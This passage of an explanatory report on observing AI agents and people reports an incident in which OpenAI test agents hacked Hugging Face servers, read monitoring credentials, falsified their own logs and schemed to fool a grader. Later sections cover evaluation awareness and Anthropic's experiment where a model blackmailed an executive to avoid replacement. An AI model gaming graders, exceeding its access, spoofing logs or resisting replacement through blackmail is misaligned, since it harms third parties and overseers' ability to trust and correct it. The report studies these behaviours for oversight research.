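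Both alerts were correct, so a more precise reviewer would not have helped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or how significant the communication was. Evidently, the people who had seen the behaviour were not the ones who could have treated it as an emergency.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face itself detected the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and then disclosed it without knowing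 who was responsible.

That disclosure came on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack nine days after the first break-in and 55 days after its staff had seen the message board.

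The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Anyone with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool, which is a good reason to keep some logs where the monitored system cannot reach them.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that they believed would read their transcripts. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's grader did not read transcripts. An agent could have received full marks by submitting an answer it had obtained by cheating.

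OpenAI had automated reviewers that read reasoning traces, but it used them mostly on its internal coding agents and less on research work such as these tests. It has since extended them to training and testing. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's claim is plausible, given how explicit the traces were. However, OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Running a reviewer on transcripts already known to be bad tests its sensitivity, but doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms.

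False alarms will now also be more disruptive. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 27 June, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the test continue, so this rule might have made more difference than a better reviewer.

A much simpler clue was task difficulty. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Kirgis and colleagues chose transcripts by starting with the tasks that almost no agent can solve, and the same method would have led a reader to the relevant transcripts here.

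### Other incidents

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Until they do, nobody can calculate a rate from a count like this, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and disclosed. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will also appear to have worse agents.

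### Reconstructing the attack

Investigators can learn a great deal from logs once they know something has happened. Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also worked out which agents had given orders to others and why the attack began. The agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers.

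The choice of transcripts affected how much the researchers could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. Some of these agents had not joined the attack, and researchers need their transcripts to work out what share of agents took part. The researchers substantially expanded and revised their account as they received more data.

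The researchers could check how complete the transcripts were because the message board was a separate record of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they had only a little over 90 percent of that activity on record.

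In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls. One transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the output of a command that should have returned "REAL". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

OpenAI's own report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Both accounts say that the agents were mainly trying to deceive automated graders rather than people.

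The greatest weakness of the reconstruction is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged one million tokens each, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years to finish them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings.

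The researchers checked samples by hand and found errors they had missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes.

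Some of their findings are therefore better supported than others. Anyone with the data could repeat the search used to count the messages. The account of the agents' goals relies much more on excerpts that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised, in some cases from transcripts that the researchers had no time to read closely.

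## How do observers record behaviour, and what mistakes do they make?

People who watch events live make errors too, and unlike readers of transcripts, they usually cannot look again. Scientists who study animals, patients and airline pilots have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies to someone watching an AI system at work.

### Whom to watch, and when

A researcher in the hospital's entrance hall cannot observe everyone, because while she writes about one patient, two others may use the booking assistant and leave. According to Stanford Medicine's *Observational Methods*, a guide for scientists who study laboratory animals, anyone testing a hypothesis by observation has to pick a sampling rule, which covers whom to watch and when, and a recording rule, which covers how to write down what they do.

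Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, compared the sampling methods that field biologists were using and worked out what each could measure. The easiest method, ad libitum sampling, is to note whatever seems interesting. This over-represents loud individuals and dramatic acts. A researcher who would certainly record a man shouting at the terminal would probably miss a woman quietly misreading the name of the site. Rates calculated from such notes are therefore unreliable, but the notes help an observer find out what to count, and they may be the only record of a rare event that nobody had anticipated.

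In focal sampling, the observer follows one individual for a fixed period and records everything relevant that individual does and when. The researcher might follow every fifth patient from the first tap on the screen to the hospital door. She could then estimate how long patients look at the confirmation, how often they ask for help and what they do just before asking. Without the every-fifth rule, she would tend to pick people who already looked confused. If a patient goes out of sight for a minute, she has to exclude that minute when calculating rates. She also sees little of the four patients in between.

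In scan sampling, an observer looks up at fixed times and notes what everyone is doing at that instant, to estimate how people divide their time. With a scan every ten minutes, a ten-hour day gives 60 scans. If the receptionist is correcting one of the assistant's bookings in 15 of them, that work takes up about a quarter of her day. Scans miss most short events. If a patient glances at the confirmation for five seconds, the observer has less than a 1 percent chance of recording it.

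An observer can also record every instance of one act, whoever does it. This gives a true rate if the act is easy to notice and rare enough for one person to keep up with. In the entrance hall, the act might be walking from the terminal to the desk to ask for help. If the observer counts 30 people doing so on a day when the log contains 240 terminal sessions, the two counts together show that about one session in eight ends at the desk.

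Altmann criticised one-zero sampling, in which the observer ticks a box if something happened at least once during an interval. An interval with one request for help gets the same tick as an interval with six, so nobody can later recover the number of requests or the time they took. A shift report with the question "Did the assistant make an error today?" has the same defect.

All these methods need adapting to software that works faster than anyone can write. A coding agent may run dozens of commands in a minute, sometimes on several tasks at once, and its log records them much better than an observer's notes could. An observer in a software company would therefore do better to follow the developer. Focal sampling could show how carefully the developer reads the agent's changes before accepting them, and counting the times the developer interrupts the agent would show how often they think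 it is going wrong.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate, even if it is well chosen. Suppose the researcher follows 40 patients a day for five days and asks each one where the appointment is, and four name the wrong building. Her best estimate is 2 percent, but a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 5 percent is compatible with her count. If she came only on weekday mornings, when fewer people with jobs visit, the error may be larger than that range implies.

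### Coding sheets and field notes

A coding sheet is a list of defined categories that the observers agree on in advance. For the booking assistant, the sheet might have columns for whether the patient asked for help, whether she named the right building and how many seconds she spent on the confirmation. Ethnographers, who study people by spending weeks or months among them, write field notes instead. They usually jot down a few words on the spot and write a full account the same day, keeping what they saw and heard separate from what they think it means.

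In an invented entry, an observer might write that the patient with the knee appointment held a pair of reading glasses throughout the session and never put them on. The sheet has no column for this detail, yet it suggests both a cause, trouble reading the screen, and a remedy, larger type. But the hospital cannot learn from one entry how many patients have this trouble.

If the hospital enlarges the type, it needs the sheet to find out whether that helped. Crockett and Ha argue, in a handbook chapter on zoo research, that only systematic data can show that a management decision contributed to a later success. It isn't enough for a zookeeper to remember that the animals seemed happier after a change, or for a hospital manager to remember fewer complaints.

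It makes sense to write field notes first and base the observation sheet on them, much as log analysts read transcripts before they build an automated reviewer. Observers often lack the time or money to do this. In *Reality Check*, a paper calling for more study of AI in real settings, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that ethnography takes more of both than using existing data, which they call "found data". Field notes are also hard to check, because nobody else can observe the same events again.

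### The Line Operations Safety Audit

Airlines have used observers widely on ordinary flights. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer, typically another pilot, rides in the cockpit's spare seat (the jumpseat) on regularly scheduled flights. AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, reports that a company called the LOSA Collaborative had by then helped more than 80 operators with nearly 150 audits, covering about 25,000 flights, or roughly 170 per audit.

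Observers record threats and errors. The manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines a threat as something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder, such as a thunderstorm or a late change of runway. An error is a departure from what the crew or the airline intended, such as entering the wrong altitude. For each threat or error, the observer notes how the crew responded and what the outcome was. The observer also writes a narrative of the flight, so an audit produces field notes as well as counts.

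Suppose air traffic control changes the runway ten minutes before landing, and the first officer enters the old runway into the flight computer. The captain notices while checking the entry, and the landing is normal. The flight recorder would contain nothing alarming, and neither pilot would be likely to file a report. The observer would record the runway change as a threat and the wrong entry as an error that the captain caught. If observers recorded this on 20 of 170 flights, the airline would know that it was relying heavily on captains to catch that mistake.

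Pilots would have good reason to refuse observers if the notes could get them fired. *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists protections among the method's essential characteristics. Participation is voluntary, the data are anonymous, confidential and not used to punish anyone, and management and the pilots' union sponsor the audit together. The FAA says the LOSA Collaborative was founded as a private organisation to protect the data.

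The protection also covers the airline, which may share its results with the regulator but does not have to, according to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006). This makes honest observation easier, but it also means that an airline could find a serious problem without passengers or the regulator learning of it.

Airlines already had two other sources, which correspond closely to the logs and reports of an AI system. Flight recorders measure speed, height and control movements far more accurately than a person in the jumpseat can. TACG's *Airline LOSA*, a page by a company that offers these audits, gives the example of an aircraft that never settles into a steady approach before landing. The recorder captures the unsteady approach, but an observer might have heard the controller's instruction that caused it, or seen the crew fall behind with a checklist. TACG has an interest in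 making this case, but it is right that flight data usually show what the aircraft did but not why.

Voluntary reports do include reasons for what happened, but the FAA points out that people file them after something has gone wrong, and pilots cannot report errors they never noticed. Accidents are also too rare for an airline to learn much from them about routine flights. An FAA-sponsored project has since extended the observation method to aircraft maintenance and to work on the ramp, where crews load and service aircraft.

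A hospital could copy most of this. Experienced nurses could sit beside colleagues who use an AI system, and the hospital could promise that no manager would see who had done what. A nurse who routinely approves the system's drafts unread is unlikely to put that in a report, and the log would show only an approval. She might also read more carefully while a colleague watched.

### Field testing in NIST's ARIA programme

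The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to study how AI systems behave when people use them. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which does not certify products, combines scripted prompts, deliberate attempts to make a system break its rules, and field tests in which people use the system realistically. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects.

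*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven chatbots. Each chatbot handled one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal for someone with dietary restrictions, and planning a trip. In a field test, people first chatted about a topic of their choice and then worked on each task until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether the information was accurate and complete, whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers or ignored their diet, and how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

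Seven NIST annotators then read 508 dialogues between them, including those from the scripted tests and the attempts at rule-breaking, and made 1,582 annotations (NIST, 2025). NIST converted the annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means more risk that the chatbot was unreliable or unfit for its purpose. The table shows scores for three of the chatbots, each on a different task, so the rows cannot be compared.

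| Task | Scripted prompts: annotators | Field tests: annotators | Field tests: testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

People who used the trip and meal planners saw less risk in them than the annotators did, but users of the television chatbot saw more. On the television task, testers gave a score of 0 for receiving spoilers, while annotators gave 3.26 for broken guardrails, NIST's rules about what a chatbot should and should not tell the user. The definitions explain part of this difference, because a chatbot also breaks a guardrail when it withholds permitted information.

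Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, offer three possible reasons why the meal planner did so much worse on scripted prompts than in its users' judgement. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the chatbot may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because there were only 19 field testers, some of the worst scores come from small samples, and the scores are reported without margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank models.

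ARIA is a useful step, but it is far from a jumpseat audit. The testers had no real trip or dinner that depended on the answer, and the assessors worked from the dialogue afterwards. A questionnaire can record how likely someone says she is to cook a recipe, but an observer in her kitchen could see that she swaps an ingredient because she distrusts the chatbot. In this report's terms, the pilot mostly produced logs and reports.

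Schwartz and colleagues, several of whom had helped design ARIA, set a higher standard for field testing. They call for repeated sessions over days or weeks, so that evaluators can see people adapt to a system. They also want evaluators to watch what people do, as well as collect surveys and logs. They envisage hundreds or thousands of participants. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation.

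### Measuring agreement between observers

The hospital can find out how much its results depend on the observer by having a second person watch the same sessions. Suppose two observers independently judge whether each of the same 100 sessions is faulty.

| | Observer B marks a fault | Observer B marks no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A marks a fault | 8 | 4 |
| Observer A marks no fault | 4 | 84 |

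The two observers agree on 92 of the 100 sessions. Most sessions are free of faults, so two people who marked sessions as faulty at random, each at the same low rate, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

Each observer marks a fault in 12 percent of sessions and no fault in 88 percent. By chance alone, both would mark a fault in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4 percent of sessions, and neither would in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4 percent. Expected agreement is therefore 78.9 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

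κ = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The observers agreed on only half of the 16 sessions that at least one of them marked, even though their kappa falls between 0.61 and 0.80, which a common rule of thumb treats as substantial agreement. With 100 sessions, the estimate is also imprecise, and the true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.37 to 0.87.

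Kappa depends heavily on how common faults are. If both observers had marked one session, each had marked four that the other had not, and neither had marked the remaining 91, they would again agree on 92 percent of sessions, but kappa would be only about 0.16. The two human teams that checked the 50 airline tasks agreed on 82 percent of them. Because about half of those tasks were defective, their kappa was 0.64, slightly higher than in the hospital example. Percent agreement alone would have made the airline checkers look much less reliable.

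The same table also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both observers missed. Observer B caught 8 of the 12 sessions that A marked, or two thirds. If B catches two thirds of all faults, the 12 that B marked must come from a total of about 18. Together the observers marked 16, so both missed about two. This estimate works only if every mark is correct and the observers miss faults independently. Two people with the same training and view of the terminal would tend to miss the same faults, and the real number would then be higher.

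### Expecting a result

An observer who expects a fault is more likely to see one. Medicine has unusually direct evidence of this, because in some clinical trials two people judged the same patients' results, and only one of them knew which treatment each patient had received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared the two sets of judgements in 21 such trials. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36 percent, measured as an odds ratio, which compares how often something happens in two groups. The estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 57 percent.

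Those assessors were mostly judging outcomes that leave some room for interpretation, and so is an observer who has to decide whether a patient looked confused or an agent was evasive. What the observer expects should matter much less for facts such as whether the patient named the right building.

The remedy is blinding, which means keeping the observer unaware of anything that could bias their judgement. If the hospital wants to compare two versions of its assistant, it can switch between them on randomly chosen days without telling the observer. Schwartz and colleagues include randomisation and blinding in their requirements for field tests. An observer can't be blinded when comparing a chatbot with a human receptionist in plain view, but someone else could judge typed versions of the conversations without knowing which ones involved the chatbot.

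Observers inside an AI company will often know what their employer suspects or hopes, which can bias what they record. To reduce this bias, they can write down in advance what would count as deception and have a colleague who doesn't know the hypothesis judge a sample of the same sessions. A high kappa, which indicates strong agreement between observers, doesn't rule out this bias, because two observers who share an expectation can make the same mistakes.

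### Drifting away from the rules

Observers can also change how they apply a category without noticing. In her first week, the researcher might record confusion only when a patient names the wrong building. By the fourth week, she may also record it when a patient hesitates. If the hospital introduced a new version of the assistant in between, the new version would look worse even if it behaved the same as the old one.

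The ARIA pilot illustrates how much annotators' reading of a rule can affect their answers. Before calibration, annotators gave 630 definite answers on whether a chatbot had broken a guardrail, and 29 percent were "yes". In another 111 cases, they could not tell. The calibrated results contain 267 answers, and 18 percent are "yes". The two sets differ in size, so some of the decrease may come from which dialogues they contain. According to NIST, annotators train on a shared scheme, give feedback to refine it and then have a second person review their work.

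Calibrating observers at the start is not enough, because they may become careless later. In *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data* (1970), the psychologist John Reid found that agreement between trained observers dropped sharply once they believed nobody was checking it. A kappa from an announced check may therefore overstate how well observers usually agree, and unannounced checks give a more accurate estimate.

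Pairs of observers who discuss difficult cases can drift away from the written definitions while still agreeing with each other. To detect this, the hospital could record some early sessions, with the patients' consent, and have an outsider code them using the original rules. Every few weeks, the observers would recode a few of these recordings, mixed in with new ones. If week-one sessions receive more marks in week six than they did at first, the observers have changed how they code.

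Another reason to keep recordings is that there are sometimes good reasons to change a definition, and an observer working only from memory cannot apply the new one to earlier sessions.

### Losing attention

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. According to Transport Topics, she was watching a video.

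ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, reports from the investigation that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her, and at that speed a car covers about 320 feet in 5.6 seconds. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, a figure the NTSB took from the driving system's data. The log therefore records precisely how late the operator reacted, but she could hardly have given a useful account of how the software had behaved in the preceding minutes.

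The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. *Death By Uber 3*, an analysis of the crash by Green, a human-factors consultant, adds that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one despite warnings from some employees.

Long hours do not explain the lapse. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Transport Topics reports that the crash happened about 45 minutes into her shift. Shorter shifts would therefore probably not have prevented the crash, but a second operator might have, by watching the road or noticing the phone.

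The evidence about today's robotaxis is much less clear. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes between July and November over roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000 miles.

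Jacobs compares this with human drivers, who have about one crash per 200,000 miles after an adjustment for unreported crashes. The comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that a private driver might never mention. But the monitors may have prevented some crashes, in which case the software alone would have done worse. Tesla redacted much of its reports, and Jacobs notes that it was hard to tell how much the software or the timing of human intervention was to blame.

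Some of the redacted material later became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. In July 2025, a remote operator took over after the monitor asked for help, then sped up, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Neither crash is evidence that the monitor had lost attention. Someone who knew only that robotaxis had crashed with monitors aboard could easily have blamed the monitors or the software, even though remote operators were driving.

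A lawsuit also accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). No court had ruled on the claim when the article appeared in July 2026. Judging whether the operators are attentive would require knowing where they were looking before each incident and how often they intervened successfully, and the crash reports include neither.

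On 13 October 2026, a private driver's Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the 22-year-old driver told authorities he had fallen asleep while the car was driving itself. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* says investigators had not confirmed that the self-driving software was on. If the driver was asleep, he could not have observed whether it was on when the car crashed, though the car's logs might show this.

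To keep monitors alert, organisations can have them work in pairs and take turns watching and taking notes, or use a camera that sounds an alarm when a monitor looks away for too long. They can also test monitors' attention. For example, a hospital whose pharmacists approve prescriptions drafted by an AI system could occasionally add a draft with a deliberate error, and have the software block it from reaching a patient. If the pharmacists catch 45 of 50 such errors in the first hour of a shift and 30 of 50 in the sixth, the hospital knows how many real errors are probably getting through and when to schedule breaks.

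## Does being watched change how people and AI systems behave?

Reactivity is any change in behaviour that observation causes, such as a nurse reading an AI system's drafts more carefully while a colleague watches. Its best-known form is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder or follow rules more closely because they know someone is watching. Good notes and high agreement between observers don't solve this problem, because the observers may all be accurately recording behaviour that stops when they leave.

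### Hand cleaning with and without an auditor

Hospitals provide unusually good evidence because many of them send auditors to the wards to check how often staff clean their hands, and some also have dispensers that record every use. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used both on two organ transplant wards over eight months. The auditors wore electronic tags, so the researchers could work out which dispensers an auditor could see at any moment. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew what the study was about.

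The researchers compared the dispensers in an auditor's sight with three other sets of readings, each of which tests a different innocent explanation.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| In an auditor's sight | 3.75 | |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 | Time of day |
| Same place, in an earlier week | 1.07 | Differences in workload |
| Same place, 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 | Auditors going where staff were already busy |

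The last comparison is the most convincing because patients' needs would rarely change so much within minutes. Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patient rooms, so the effect seems to have been limited to the hallways where staff could see the auditor. The counts don't show whether staff did the extra cleaning when it protects patients.

In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) tried to estimate how often staff clean their hands when nobody is watching. On ten mornings in a German intensive care unit, a trained student openly observed two rooms and found that staff cleaned their hands on 70 percent of the occasions specified by the World Health Organization. Disinfectant dispensers averaged 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions, and 2.6 in the same rooms on mornings without an observer.

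From the dispenser data, the researchers calculated that the observed 70 percent should be reduced by about 24 percent, to a true figure of about 53 percent. But 2.6 is a third less than 3.9, which would make the true figure about 47 percent. Both estimates assume that staff had just as many reasons to clean their hands on the other mornings.

The size of the effect may also depend on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 percent in the same unit over the years. Rahe and colleagues attribute the difference to the specialist's authority, although the two observers may also have judged some cases differently. The amount of disinfectant per use hardly changed when the student was there, so an observer can affect one behaviour without changing a closely related one.

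### Does the effect wear off?

Hand-hygiene studies give little reason to expect staff to keep up their improved behaviour after an observer leaves. Fewer of them examine whether staff return to their old habits while the observer is still there. For *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues sent auditors to two transplant wards for an hour at a time. Staff cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, the increase ended as soon as the observer left. Rahe and colleagues conclude that staff already knew what to do, so more training would be unlikely to help.

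Visits of an hour or two are too short to show whether people get used to an observer. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne effect*, studied this with clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They asked patients, including some seen before the research team arrived, what the clinician had done during the consultation. Quality was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it did, and then fell close to its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations.

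The hospital's researcher could therefore leave her first day or two in the entrance hall out of her results. But she shouldn't assume that everyone will relax so quickly. A receptionist who thinks the notes will affect her job has a reason to stay careful for months.

### The dispute over the original studies

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where researchers varied working conditions from 1924 until the early 1930s. In the popular account, workers produced more whenever the researchers changed the lighting, even when they made it dimmer, because the workers responded to the attention.

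The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the data from the lighting experiments, which people had believed lost. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), they report that the famous pattern wasn't in the data, although they found weaker hints of an effect. One source of confusion was that the original experimenters changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose the next day, but it also rose on Mondays when the lighting hadn't changed.

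A later experiment at the factory followed five women who assembled telephone relays. Their output rose, but managers also changed their pay and rest breaks and replaced two of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from being watched.

Definitions of the Hawthorne effect also vary considerably. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines* notes that their most consistent element is a change in behaviour because people know someone is observing them. The dispenser studies measure that change directly, and their evidence does not depend on whether it occurred in the original Hawthorne studies.

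### What an AI system can notice

A language model can react only to the text, images or sound it receives as input. A researcher sitting silently in the entrance hall is not part of the booking assistant's input, and neither is the software that stores the session. If a patient types the same words on a day with an observer and a day without one, the assistant cannot tell the two days apart.

That changes if the input contains a sign of the observer. A patient might type that a lady with a clipboard is asking about the booking, or the hospital might add a line to the assistant's instructions saying that evaluators will read its replies. An agent that reads a company's email could find an announcement that outside evaluators have arrived. The task can also reveal that it is a test, as with the file path containing the word "benchmark" in AgentHarm.

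Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility unprompted, and it may consider the possibility without changing its behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure the ability, the unprompted awareness and the change in behaviour separately.

### Telling tests from real use

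In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated how likely a model was to give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would produce a result of 0.5, and perfect recognition would produce 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

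The models were partly detecting writing style. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. Collecting the real transcripts from different models could therefore change the ranking.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on models' awareness of being tested, because a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

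### How often models bring it up themselves

In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described how quickly models' unprompted awareness of being tested had grown (Hobbhahn, 2025). Apollo first saw it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggested in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases that it might be in a test. In later research with OpenAI, Apollo compared two versions of a model from the same run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards responses with high scores, and found that awareness rose from 2 percent in the early version to 20.6 percent in the late one.

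That run was meant to improve the model's capabilities, so the increase was not simply a side effect of safety training. In a separate, small run, the researchers removed examples in which the model mentioned being tested, but its awareness of being tested still increased.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo report in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of one kind of test, compared with the 1 or 2 percent in Hobbhahn's talk. Comparing percentages from different tests is therefore unlikely to show which model is more aware of being evaluated.

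A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for this in the internal numerical states of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model wrote about it in 0.8 percent, so someone who read only the transcripts would have missed most of these cases.

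The problem persists in more recent models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic calls evaluation awareness significant and says the model does not always express it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness in writing significantly more than earlier models did.

Even one company's measurements can conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that written awareness was higher than in recent models, while data from Anthropic's auditing tool suggested it was lower. Anthropic seemed confident that the tool was wrong.

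### Does a suspected test change behaviour?

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model managed email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had few ways to prevent the replacement other than blackmail, and counted how often the model resorted to it.

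In one version of a blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 percent and that it was a test in 64.8 percent. In the rest, it did not clearly choose either. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real, compared with 6.5 percent of those it called a test.

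This striking difference does not prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because something else in the model's reasoning may have led to both. Anthropic also warns that the model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. It says it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

The question about testing may itself have changed the results. The percentages imply that Opus 4 used blackmail in at most about 30 percent of the 500 runs, even counting every run where it took no position on whether it was being tested. Without the question, it had used blackmail in 96 percent of runs of one version of the scenario and 86 percent of another. If the setups were otherwise comparable, the question made the model use blackmail much less often.

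Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to isolating the cause by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of these actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages into other runs. Apollo Research concludes that o3 behaved significantly worse when it didn't speculate about being evaluated.

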